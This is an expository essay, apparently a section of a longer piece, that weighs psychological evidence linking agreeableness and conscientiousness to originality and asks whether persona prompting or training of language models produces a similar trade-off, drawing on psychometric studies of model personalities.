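# Human personality traits, language-model personas and the trade-off with originality

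## What a personality trait is and what a model persona is

Personality psychologists study traits, which are lasting differences in how people think, feel and act. Some of their research links two traits, agreeableness and conscientiousness, to lower originality, so a manager who hires only the most compliant applicants may lose some original thinkers. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make a choice that seems similar when they instruct a model to be compliant. It is unclear whether they lose originality too, because they are adding a few sentences to one program's input rather than choosing among people who already differ. How far the comparison holds depends on what a trait is in a person and what, if anything, corresponds to it in a model.

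### Traits and trait scores

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, which psychologists measure by comparing people with one another. According to Noba's textbook module *Personality Traits*, a tendency is a trait only if people show it fairly consistently across situations, keep it over time, and differ from one another in it. Talkativeness meets all three conditions, but walking on two legs does not count as a trait because nearly everyone does it.

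The most widely used list of traits came out of the dictionary. In the 1930s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English words that describe people and began to look for words that go together. Someone whom others call friendly is usually sociable as well, so one trait can stand for both words. Later researchers did this sorting with factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding such clusters, and arrived at five broad traits, the Big Five:

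- Openness: the tendency to appreciate new art, ideas, values and feelings.
- Conscientiousness: the tendency to be orderly, dutiful, hard-working and self-controlled.
- Extraversion: the tendency to be talkative, sociable and dominant.
- Agreeableness: the tendency to be cooperative, trusting and considerate, and to go along with others.
- Neuroticism: the tendency to feel anxiety, anger and sadness often.

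Compliance, the quality the manager is hiring for, falls under two of the five traits. The breakdown that Noba reproduces lists "compliant" under agreeableness and "dutiful" under conscientiousness, although psychologists have not settled on one list of components. The five scores are mostly independent, so an applicant can be very dutiful and still quarrelsome.

A trait score comes from a questionnaire. One common questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 items, 60 for each trait. Agreeing with "I get chores done right away" raises the conscientiousness score, while agreeing with "I break rules" lowers it (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025, *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*). Each answer is scored from 1 to 5, so the total for one trait lies between 60 and 300. A conscientiousness total of 200 means little until it is compared with other people's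 scores. It is average if most people score near 200, but unusually high if most score near 160. A correlation between agreeableness and originality therefore describes how people rank relative to one another on the two measures (a between-person relation), and the manager can use it because hiring is a choice among people.

### Scoring originality with a brick

Most psychologists define creativity by two requirements, originality and effectiveness. Kim and Runco note in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that this definition is widely accepted, although researchers have had trouble turning it into a score. Originality is how uncommon or novel an idea is, regardless of its usefulness. A study that measures creativity as a whole may therefore provide little information about originality, because a useful but fairly ordinary idea can still score well.

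Tests of originality usually call for divergent thinking, or producing many different answers to an open question. The best-known test gives people a common object, such as a brick, and asks for unusual uses. The publisher's description, Mind Garden's *Alternate Uses*, traces the test to a version that J. P. Guilford and others designed in 1954. Researchers normally score the answers in four ways, and *The impact of physical exercise on convergent and divergent thinking* (Colzato, Szapora and colleagues, 2013) gives rules for all four.

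Suppose a hundred people take the test and one of them, Anna, gives five uses for a brick: build a wall, build an oven, use it as a bookstand, use it as a doorstop to prevent a door slamming shut in a strong wind, and grind it into pigment.

- Fluency is the number of answers, so Anna scores 5.
- Flexibility is the number of different categories. The wall and the oven are both things to build, the bookstand and the doorstop both hold something in place, and the pigment stands alone, which makes 3.
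- Elaboration is the amount of detail. A plain "doorstop" would earn nothing, but Anna gets one point for the slamming door and another for the wind, so 2.
- Originality is rarity within the group. An answer that only 5% of the group gave earns one point and an answer that only 1% gave earns two. If five people thought of the bookstand, one person thought of the pigment and the other uses were common, Anna scores 3.

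Two more invented respondents show how much the scores can differ. Ben lists ten common things to build. Carla's only answer is the pigment, which nobody else in her group thinks of.

| Respondent | Fluency | Flexibility | Elaboration | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Like a trait score, an originality score depends on the comparison group. The pigment might earn no points among a hundred paint-makers. The score also depends on the scoring rule. In *The rhythmic mind*, a study of music and creativity that asked for uses of a brick, an answer earned two points if fewer than 2% of participants gave it. A use that 1.5% of people named would therefore earn two points there but only one under the rule of Colzato and colleagues. Other researchers don't score rarity and instead ask trained judges to rate each idea from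 1 to 5.

Whether originality scores are added or averaged makes a larger difference. Anna has a higher total than Carla, 3 to 2, but her average per answer is 0.6 against Carla's 2. *The rhythmic mind* used totals, while *The Relation between Resting State Connectivity and Creativity in Adolescents* averaged judges' ratings over each person's answers. The choice matters for language models, which can list hundreds of uses for a brick in a minute and would gain points on a total just by giving more answers.

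Some evidence suggests that quantity and originality are separate in practice. *Stage 2 Registered Report Personal factors and group creative outcomes*, a meta-analysis of creativity in groups, pooled seven studies and estimated the correlation between the number of ideas and their originality at -0.01. The uncertainty is wide (-0.30 to 0.29), so a modest relation in either direction remains possible.

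### How a language model comes to show a persona

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They give it a vast collection of books, news articles, code and web forums and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well how a passage continues. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that good prediction requires modelling people. To continue an argument on a forum, a model has to reproduce how each participant writes and account for what each one wants. In one of their examples, a model that had been through this first stage of training completed a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, and David, who wants the job himself, provides a lukewarm reference. To write this plausibly, the model needs some representation of David's ambition. Marks and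 colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

A model trained only to predict text can already serve as a crude assistant. Given a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", it predicts the Assistant's reply. One early method placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Developers now turn the model into an assistant through post-training, a later stage that changes the model's weights by reinforcing helpful, accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. The result is a default persona, the character the model shows when nobody has asked for another.

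When someone uses a finished model, its weights stay fixed and only the input varies. The input usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user may never see. The user's messages and the model's replies follow in order. The model generates each new word from all of this text, so the instructions, the user's requests and the course of the conversation can each shift the persona, which here means the character a model presents in a given conversation. For example, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that coding questions kept models close to their default character, while emotional disclosures from the user drew them away from it.

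A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a model which character, role or trait level to adopt. Fitz and colleagues wrote such prompts from lists of adjectives. Their prompt for low conscientiousness told the model to respond as someone "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy", with seven more similar adjectives, and then asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the item about chores described it. Prompts for low, medium and high levels of a trait moved the scores towards 1, 3 and 5.

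The same weights can run many personas at once. One model can serve thousands of conversations, writing as a pirate in one and as an auditor in another because the preceding text differs. Lu and colleagues asked three models to play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. In some answers the model refused the role, and in others it played the role while still describing itself as an AI.

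*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tested whether a model's assigned persona can be identified from its text. A statistical classifier trained only on words and letter sequences picked the correct persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance. It also did far better than chance within each single model's output. This is good evidence that one model writes differently under different personas. It is weaker evidence that the personas differ in temperament, because a classifier can recognise a persona by its subject matter, such as a nurse's frequent mentions of patients.

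Developers can also train a chosen character into the weights. In *Open Character Training* (2025), researchers did this for 11 personas on three small models. They wrote a "constitution" for each character, trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and then trained it further on generated introspective text. A persona prompt works only while it remains in the input, whereas a trained character persists across conversations. "Making a model compliant" can mean prompting or training, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

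### The inference from people to models

The step from the manager's case to the developer's can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. In people, agreeableness and conscientiousness go with lower originality.
2. Language models have these traits in a relevant sense.
3. What links the traits to originality in people also links them in models.
4. Therefore, a more compliant model will be less original.

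Psychologists disagree about premise 1. *The Language of Creativity* reviews research that fairly consistently links low agreeableness to creativity, and links conscientiousness to more creativity in some fields and less in others. *An examination of the role of Big Five personality traits*, a study of staff at Sudanese public universities, found that agreeableness and conscientiousness were both associated with more creativity at work.

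Whether premise 2 holds depends on what "in a relevant sense" means. Models produce trait scores, and persona prompts change them, but a prompt that describes the model as lazy and disorganized nearly supplies the answer to a later question about chores. The model has also done exactly what the prompt told it to do, which in a person would look like dutifulness. Behaviour outside the questionnaire would be better evidence. When Fitz and colleagues prompted models for low conscientiousness, scores fell by 20 to 40 percentage points on safety tests and substantially on a test of general knowledge. But this too may only show that the models followed the prompt, since its adjectives included "extremely careless" and a model that follows it will answer test questions carelessly. Fitz and colleagues also caution that human trait categories may suit models poorly, because statistical analyses of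 model outputs have found partly different dimensions.

Premise 3 concerns the cause of the human correlation. Suppose, for illustration, that agreeable people keep odd ideas to themselves because they dislike friction with colleagues. A model has no colleagues, so it would show the same link only if something else produced it, such as a pattern it had learned from the writing of agreeable people.

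Three views of the argument are possible, and they part ways over premises 2 and 3:

- Those who think that models inherit the trade-off from human text accept all three premises, on the ground that a model which learns to imitate people also learns which of their qualities occur together.
- Those who think that a model has no single temperament reject premise 2, because a tendency that changes with the prompt is not a lasting one, and they reject premise 3 with it, because a correlation across different people does not show what happens when one system changes its persona.
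- Those who think that the default character works like a temperament accept premise 2 for that character alone and leave premise 3 open, since any link with originality could come from post-training and would have to be measured in models directly.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues for a version of this last idea. It holds that, to the extent that a model has a "self", that self is the Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes. On such a view, the conclusion could be true even if the human correlation were zero, because post-training might make a model both more compliant and less original without one causing the other.

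## What the human evidence says about agreeableness, conscientiousness and originality

The best-known evidence for premise 1 is Feist's (1998) *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity*, which pooled the results of earlier studies. It compared the personalities of scientists and non-scientists, of more creative and less creative scientists, and of artists and non-artists. The earlier studies had used many different questionnaires, so Feist sorted their scales under the Big Five. Because he studied creative achievement rather than originality, the comparisons show what kind of person becomes a scientist, an artist or a successful scientist, and are only indirect evidence about original ideas.

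### Scientists and artists

Feist expressed each difference as an effect size, the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely scores spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

*Predicting interest in and attitudes toward science from personality and need for cognition* (2012) restates the results of an earlier analysis that pooled 26 studies comparing scientists with non-scientists. The studies covered nearly 5,000 scientists and science students. Scientists scored 0.51 standard deviations higher than non-scientists on conscientiousness but only 0.11 higher on openness. If scores follow a bell curve, the average scientist is more conscientious than about 70% of non-scientists.

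Later summaries of the meta-analysis describe conscientiousness as good for scientific creativity. *The Language of Creativity*, which Feist co-wrote, links the trait to more creativity in science and less in art. The gap of 0.51 is weak support for the claim about science, because it shows who goes into the field, not who has new ideas there. Feist counted students of science, engineering and technology as scientists, whether or not they had original ideas. His 2012 data suggest that conscientiousness draws people slightly towards science. Among 655 undergraduates, the correlation between conscientiousness and interest in science was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

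Feist's comparison of more and less creative scientists is more relevant, because everyone in it does the same broad kind of work. *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*, Matuschak's page of personal notes on this research, reports that the more creative scientists scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on openness and 0.39 higher on extraversion. Its list of Big Five differences does not include agreeableness or conscientiousness, which suggests that neither gap stood out. The more creative scientists also scored higher on several scales of another questionnaire, including tolerance (0.77), flexibility (0.55) and achievement through independent work (0.50). Someone can be flexible and independent without being careless or unkind, and the high tolerance score fits poorly with the stereotype of creative people as hostile.

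The comparison of artists with non-artists gives the clearest support for premise 1. According to the summary in *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values*, Feist's artists, who were mostly painters and sculptors, were less conscientious, cautious, reliable, conventional and conformist than non-artists. They were also less warm, which suggests lower agreeableness. But agreeableness mattered little across the whole meta-analysis. *The Language of Creativity* reports that agreeableness and neuroticism had the smallest relations to creativity of the five traits, both negative.

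Other comparisons of people in the arts disagree with Feist's and with one another. *Individual characteristics in arts management careers* found that arts students were less conscientious but more agreeable than business students. *Creativity and mental health*, a study of writers and musicians, found that both groups scored higher than controls on conscientiousness and agreeableness. The gap in agreeableness between the musicians and the controls works out at about 1.7 standard deviations, more than three times Feist's gap in conscientiousness between scientists and non-scientists. The musicians and writers also scored higher on the other three traits, including neuroticism, so the groups may have differed in how they were recruited or how they answered questionnaires. The study is therefore poor evidence that agreeableness helps creativity, and it doesn't support the claim that agreeableness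 hinders it.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating "the arts" as one field. A painter can ignore other people's preferences for months, but an orchestral violinist has to play what the other violinists play. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* makes the related point that a motive to conform need not keep people from performing in an ensemble.

### Creativity at work

Research in companies mostly contradicts premise 1 about conscientiousness. Zare and Flinchbaugh (2019), in *Voice, creativity, and big five personality traits*, pooled earlier studies of creativity and of "voice", which in management research means speaking up with suggestions or concerns. They found that openness, extraversion and conscientiousness all predicted both well. They did not list agreeableness as a good predictor.

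A study of 171 consultants and analysts at one American firm, *Different personality factors drive work and non-work creativity* (2023), provides figures for both traits. The employees described their own personalities on a 50-item questionnaire. Their supervisors then rated their creativity at work on 13 items, such as "Suggests new ways of performing work tasks". The employees also marked which of 34 creative activities they had done outside work in the past year, such as drawing a cartoon or making up a joke. The correlations were as follows:

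| Trait | Creativity at work (supervisor's rating) | Creativity outside work (employee's own list) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Extraversion | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | -0.08 |
| Agreeableness | -0.10 | 0.11 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.07 | -0.06 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 171 people. For conscientiousness at work, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.11 to 0.39, so the relation is very likely positive in this firm. For agreeableness at work, the interval is about -0.25 to 0.05, so supervisors may have seen agreeable employees as somewhat less creative, or as no less creative.

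Outside work the signs of both correlations flip, although neither is reliably different from zero. This doesn't establish that conscientiousness helps at work but not at home, because the measures differed as well as the setting. Supervisors judged the work, whereas employees reported their own hobbies, and the hobby score is the number of kinds of things a person did, regardless of how unusual they were. Someone who drew an ordinary cartoon gets the same point as someone who drew a brilliant one.

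Conscientiousness is also positively linked to creativity in jobs that people rarely think of as creative. Xu and Cheng (2025), in *How Does Conscientiousness Relate to Employee Creativity?*, surveyed 260 assembly workers and their supervisors at three Chinese manufacturing firms and found that more conscientious workers were more creative. All three firms encouraged new ideas and ran quarterly competitions for them. But the study counted slight improvements to existing techniques as creative, and a worker can make many of these without having an idea that would count as rare in the brick test. The same doubt applies to the positive results from Sudanese university staff.

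### Who judges, and what they judge

Supervisors may overrate the creativity of conscientious employees. People who think well of someone in one respect tend to rate them well in others, a bias called the halo effect, and conscientious employees generally receive better overall ratings. A supervisor who values an analyst for meeting every deadline may therefore also rate her as creative. *Different personality factors drive work and non-work creativity* acknowledges that this bias could explain the correlation of 0.26. The researchers did not collect ratings of overall performance, so they could not check whether conscientiousness still predicted creativity among employees whom supervisors considered equally good.

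Asking people to rate themselves does not solve the problem. In *Relating Personality and Creativity* (2019), researchers gave 224 undergraduates a personality questionnaire and six measures of creativity. Personality accounted for 35% of the variation in self-reported creativity, but only 15% of the variation in creativity rated by others. One likely reason is that students with a high opinion of themselves describe both their personality and their creativity favorably, which makes the two look more closely related than they are.

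The same caution applies to Karwowski and Lebuda's meta-analysis of creative self-beliefs, meaning people's opinions of their own creativity. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) gives the pooled correlations with these beliefs as 0.47 for openness, 0.26 for extraversion and 0.13 for conscientiousness. More conscientious people therefore tend to consider themselves slightly more creative. This does not mean their ideas are more original, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that they are markedly uncreative, unless they are badly mistaken about themselves.

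Results also depend on whether researchers measure ideas or finished work. Carla, who thought of grinding a brick into pigment, earns her originality score just for writing the idea down. To earn a high rating from a supervisor at a paint company, she would have to test the pigment, fix what went wrong and persuade someone to sell it. *Shared variance in creative self-beliefs* attributes the disposition to create to openness, and the discipline and perseverance needed to complete something to conscientiousness. If that is right, conscientiousness could raise a person's creative output without changing the originality of each idea, or even while lowering it a little. The undergraduates' results fit this account loosely, since personality explained 28% of the variation in what they had produced and 18% of the variation in their creative potential. However, those percentages are for the whole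 personality questionnaire, not conscientiousness alone.

Tests of divergent thinking come closest to measuring originality, because people taking them only have to produce ideas. *Creativity, Divergent Thinking, and Openness to Experience* (McCrae, 1987) compared the divergent-thinking scores of 268 men with their personality scores. Men who were more open to experience consistently scored higher on divergent thinking, but these scores had no consistent relation to agreeableness or conscientiousness.

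This is the most direct evidence against premise 1, but it has two weaknesses. The men took the thinking tests between 1959 and 1972 and the personality tests from 1980 onwards, so the comparison relies on people's traits staying fairly stable for at least eight years. The sample was also too small to detect very weak relations. With 268 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 in either direction to be statistically significant, so McCrae could easily have missed a true correlation of -0.10, though he was unlikely to have missed one of -0.30.

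The student studies that Xu and Cheng review are no more consistent. In one, conscientious students were more creative, but in another, conscientious students in Britain and the United States scored lower on a measure of having and using ideas. A comparison of Chinese and American undergraduates found no significant relation in either country.

### Why the traits might lower originality

Researchers have suggested several reasons why agreeable or conscientious people might be less original, and each one predicts a trade-off only under certain conditions.

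Some researchers have found a negative relation between conscientiousness and creativity. One explanation, mentioned in *Different personality factors drive work and non-work creativity*, is that conscientious people tend to obey rules and conform to established standards. A person who checks each idea against what is usual will discard many original ones. How much this matters depends on the norm. The manufacturing firms that Xu and Cheng studied held competitions for new ideas, so a conscientious worker there has a duty to look for them.

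Conflict avoidance is a more natural explanation in the case of agreeableness. *The Language of Creativity* describes creative people as prone to challenging norms and sometimes arrogant or hostile. A proposal to change how a department works usually implies that someone has been doing it badly, so an agreeable employee may prefer to say nothing. Zare and Flinchbaugh's meta-analysis gives this idea some indirect support. Most of the Big Five traits had similar relations to creativity and to speaking up, which suggests that workplace measures of creativity depend partly on whether people voice their ideas.

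If conflict avoidance is the main cause, agreeable people have as many original ideas as anyone else but share fewer of them. Agreeableness should then lower supervisors' ratings of an employee's suggestions but not the employee's scores on private tests, such as listing uses for a brick. The existing figures fit this pattern, with a correlation of -0.10 for supervisors' ratings and no consistent relation in McCrae's tests. But they would also fit a true correlation of zero in both cases, so they provide only weak support.

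A third explanation is that conscientious people prefer order. Xu and Cheng argue that conscientious employees under heavy time pressure fall back on existing procedures because the known method is the safer way to finish on time. They also point out that conscientiousness has two parts, which can conflict. Dependability, the careful and dutiful part, favours routine, while striving for achievement favours whatever improves results, including a new method if the old one is holding the person back. A single conscientiousness score combines the two, so people with equal scores may respond to the same problem quite differently.

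Which part has more effect seems to depend on the workplace. Xu and Cheng describe a 2001 finding by George and Zhou that highly conscientious employees showed low creativity when their supervisors monitored them closely and their coworkers were unsupportive. Suppose a conscientious clerk thinks of a quicker way to process invoices. If her supervisor checks every step against the manual, doing her duty means following it, but if he asks her each month what she would improve, it means telling him her idea.

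Xu and Cheng similarly found that, among their assembly workers, the relation between conscientiousness and creativity varied with the combination of time pressure and trust in the leader. They had predicted that conscientiousness would help creativity most when time pressure was moderate and workers trusted their leader. Workers under too little pressure have no reason to change a routine that already works, and those under too much have no time to experiment. Trust matters because a new method may fail, and a careful person is more willing to take that risk if she expects her supervisor to back her.

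Researchers have had less success turning such findings into general rules. Xu and Cheng cite one study in which conscientious employees were more creative in organisations whose cultures emphasised results and innovation, and another that found no such effect. They also cite a study of British financial employees in which conscientious people showed less innovative behaviour the longer they had been with their employer. In another study, job complexity made no difference. The combined effect of a trait and a work setting is hard to estimate from a few hundred people, so some of the reported effects may be due to chance. But the conclusion that conscientiousness has no single effect on creativity across all settings does not depend on any one of them.

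### What a small trade-off costs

A weak correlation can still matter to someone who selects for an extreme, such as the manager who hires only the most compliant applicants. To illustrate a small trade-off, suppose that agreeableness and originality correlate at -0.10. The figure is only illustrative because it comes from the consultants, where the correlation was with rated creativity and was not statistically significant.

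At a correlation of -0.10, a person's expected originality falls by a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of agreeableness. If both scores follow a bell curve, people in the top 1% on agreeableness average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected originality is 2.67 × -0.10, or about 0.27 standard deviations below the mean. Less strict selection costs less:

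| Whom the manager hires | Average agreeableness | Expected originality | Hires in the top tenth on originality, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The more agreeable half | 0.80 | -0.08 | about 9 |
| The most agreeable 10% | 1.75 | -0.18 | about 7 |
| The most agreeable 1% | 2.67 | -0.27 | about 6 |

Among 100 people from the most agreeable 1%, about 39 would still be more original than the average person, compared with 50 in a random group. The manager would have little reason to assume that a particular agreeable applicant lacks original ideas, since agreeableness accounts for only 1% of the differences in originality between people at this correlation. Selecting this strictly for agreeableness would be more of a concern if the firm depended on a handful of exceptionally original staff, because the selected group would include about 40% fewer people from the top tenth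 for originality than a random group.

Suppose the manager also values dutifulness, and adds each applicant's agreeableness and conscientiousness scores together with equal weight. In the consultants' data, the two traits correlate with each other at 0.19, and the combined score's correlation with supervisor-rated creativity becomes positive, at about 0.10. If she hired the top 1% on this score, she would expect staff who rate about 0.28 standard deviations above average on creativity at work. Some of that gain may be a halo effect, and the combined score's correlation with creativity outside work is close to zero. Even so, these figures give no reason to think that selecting for both traits at once lowers creativity.

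The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of Premise 1. There is no general trade-off between conscientiousness and originality. The relation is negative among painters and sculptors, mostly positive in workplaces, and undetectable in McCrae's divergent-thinking tests. A small negative relation between agreeableness and originality is plausible, but the evidence does not rule out zero. If the effect is real, much of it may be in which ideas people are willing to say aloud.

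If the correlation between agreeableness and originality is -0.10, a person two standard deviations above average in agreeableness would be expected to score 0.4 standard deviations lower in originality than a person two standard deviations below average. If an agreeable persona lowered a language model's originality by much more than that, the human correlation alone could not explain the drop.

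## The view that models inherit the trade-off from human text

On this view, a model has to learn about people to predict their writing, and certain traits tend to occur together in people. Someone who apologises twice for a late reply, for example, will probably also thank the reader and avoid swearing. A model that has learned these patterns should respond to a prompt for one trait by also showing the traits that usually accompany it. If agreeable people are less original, an agreeable persona should be less original too, even if the prompt never mentions originality.

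The origin of the Big Five makes this view more plausible, because psychologists derived the traits from words that go together, and a model trained on text also learns which words go together. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) based their prompts on psychology's lexical hypothesis, the idea that the important differences between people leave traces in ordinary language.

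### The argument as a conditional probability

A model writes by sampling at random from possible continuations, choosing likelier ones more often. Its probability of giving a particular answer is P(answer | task, persona), where the bar means "given". On this view, the persona affects that probability through correlations found in the training text.

Suppose the persona prompt is "You are a dutiful records clerk who follows every procedure" and the task is to name a use for a brick. The model has seen many passages by and about such clerks. If most of them show conventional people, the prompt makes a conventional writer more likely, and conventional writers build walls with bricks. In symbols:

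P(answer | task, persona) = Σ P(answer | task, writer) × P(writer | persona)

The sum is over the kinds of writer that the model has learned to imitate. The formula assumes that the persona affects the answer only by changing how likely each kind is. As a made-up example, suppose there are two kinds. Conventional writers give a rare use 5% of the time, and inventive writers do so 25% of the time.

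| Prompt | Conventional writers | Inventive writers | Chance of a rare use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Dutiful clerk | 70% | 30% | 11% |

The clerk prompt lowers the chance of a rare answer by about a quarter, even though it doesn't mention imagination. The persona might make less difference if the task asks for unusual uses, because that request already favours inventive writers and a dutiful clerk would try to fulfil it.

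The argument holds only if real models have learned traits as coherent groups, and if a prompt for one quality also changes others that it does not name.

### Whether models have coherent traits

The most thorough evidence on the first point comes from *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models from Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and a 44-item alternative.

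Calculating correlations requires more than one set of scores from each model, so the researchers created 1,250 simulated respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing each item and five wordings of the rating scale. One biography describes a person who blogs about saltwater aquariums and is allergic to peanuts. The model rated each item separately, without access to its other ratings, so it could not make its answers consistent by copying earlier ones.

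The scores then had to pass four tests:

- Reliability: the items for one trait have to agree with one another. Three standard statistics for this, which have a maximum of 1, each had to reach 0.70.
- Convergent validity: the two questionnaires have to give similar results for the same trait, with a correlation of at least 0.60.
- Discriminant validity: that correlation has to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Otherwise the questionnaires may be measuring one general quality under five names.
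- Criterion validity: each trait has to relate to other qualities as it does in people. The models filled in 11 further scales for this, on mood, aggression, values and creative self-image.

The results of the second and third tests show how much depended on post-training. The number in most of the model names is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Post-trained to follow instructions | Same-trait correlation | Margin over other traits |
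|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | -0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | -0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

All six models without post-training failed. Seven of the twelve post-trained models reached the required margin of 0.40, although a second table in the 2023 preprint lists two of them, Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, just below it. The small models did worst.

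The criterion test is the most relevant to originality. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.73 with valuing conformity, which is one of the proposed reasons why conscientious people might be less original. In the larger post-trained PaLM and Llama 2 models, openness correlated with creative self-image at 0.59 to 0.84. But a model can rate itself as highly creative without being able to produce original ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick.

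The failure of the models without post-training is a problem for the imitation argument. If a model learns the bundles by predicting human text, it should show them without further training. A defender can reply that a model without post-training has learned the bundles but does not reliably follow an instruction to answer as the aquarium owner, so its ratings are close to noise. Serapio-García and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that the abilities behind instruction-following also help models to emulate traits. The reply is reasonable, but the results would look the same if post-training had created the pattern. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to have the untuned models continue stories about agreeable and disagreeable characters, which is closer to their training, and score what the characters say.

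### Whether one trait brings others with it

In a further experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues used prompts to set the models' traits. They used 104 adjectives in opposite pairs, such as "irresponsible" and "responsible", and graded each pair in nine steps from "extremely irresponsible" to "extremely responsible". Each prompt combined a biography with the adjectives for one trait. In eleven of the twelve models they tested, the average correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80.

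This shows that the models followed the prompt. Carry-over would appear in the traits that the prompt left out, but their scores were fairly stable. In one 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, the median openness score stayed near 3.00, the middle of the scale, whichever other trait the prompt targeted. Conscientiousness and neuroticism scores moved more, but less than when a prompt targeted them directly. Serapio-García and colleagues reported this stability as a success because they wanted to control one trait at a time, but someone who expects traits to change together would have predicted less of it.

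Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, doubted that prompts could produce more than surface traits. One of their concerns was that prompts often borrow their wording from the questionnaires that later score the model. They trained traits into models instead, starting from the writing of people whose personalities were known:

1. They took 846,304 Facebook posts that came with their authors' Big Five scores. For each trait, they selected posts by the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring thirds of authors and trained a small model to complete a post from its first five words. One post begins "who's got time to eat?" and continues "I'll just have a can of frosting."
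2. They used these small models to steer a larger one as it wrote replies in 10,000 everyday social scenarios. At each word, they added the small model's scores for the possible next words, at half weight, to the larger model's own. This gave 100,000 short dialogues, divided equally among high and low levels of the five traits.
3. They trained two Llama 3 models on the dialogues by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the replies. In direct preference optimization, it learns to prefer the reply with the requested trait level to the reply with the opposite level.

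The trained models still received a prompt that named the trait and level, so the study compares prompting alone with prompting plus training. Trait scores differed little between the two. On the IPIP-NEO, the larger model with prompting alone averaged 4.9 out of 5 when asked for a high level of a trait and 1.4 when asked for a low level. After either kind of training, it averaged 4.9 and 1.2.

Li and colleagues also checked whether traits went together in the models as they do in people, using questionnaire data from about 619,000 human respondents. The correlations most relevant to originality are these:

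| Pair of traits | People | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness and openness | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Each prompt named only one trait, so the strong correlations are good evidence that prompting for one trait also changes the traits associated with it. For example, a model told to be agreeable also became more conscientious.

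But the models' traits do not correlate in quite the same way as human traits. Li and colleagues measured the overall mismatch on a scale from 0 (identical) to 10. Supervised fine-tuning came closest to people at 1.55, compared with 2.06 for preference optimization and 2.10 for prompting. They conclude that the trained models capture human correlations better, which is true for the five traits as a whole but not for agreeableness and conscientiousness, the pair that matters most to a developer who wants a compliant assistant. These two traits were already too closely correlated under prompting, and training on human posts moved their correlation further from the human figure.

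Some of the excess may be an artefact. The model correlations appear to come from only ten personas, one high and one low for each trait. Comparing extremes usually gives larger correlations than comparing a full range of people.

The missing link between conscientiousness and openness is harder to reconcile with this view. If the human correlation of 0.32 held in a model, and the two scores were equally spread out, a prompt that raised conscientiousness by 3 points would raise openness by about 1 point. But Flan-PaLM's openness score hardly changed, and the prompted Llama models showed almost no correlation. The two studies' results differ for extraversion, which had little effect on openness in Flan-PaLM but was strongly related to it in Llama 3. It seems that prompting for one trait also changes some of the traits that correlate with it in people but not others, and that which ones change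 depends on the model or the wording.

### Whether behaviour follows

Li and colleagues also gave the models eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, ranging from school mathematics to common sense. Neither they nor Serapio-García and colleagues measured originality, so these tests are the closest either study comes to measuring an ability that the prompt doesn't mention. The table gives the larger model's average scores in percent, which can be compared with its score of 54.5 without a persona.

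| Trait | Prompting (high / low) | Supervised fine-tuning (high / low) | Preference optimization (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 47.9 / 41.9 | 60.9 / 56.9 | 53.1 / 42.2 |
| Agreeableness | 53.6 / 50.5 | 60.4 / 57.2 | 49.7 / 51.3 |
| Openness | 54.0 / 53.7 | 60.5 / 58.9 | 54.3 / 56.0 |
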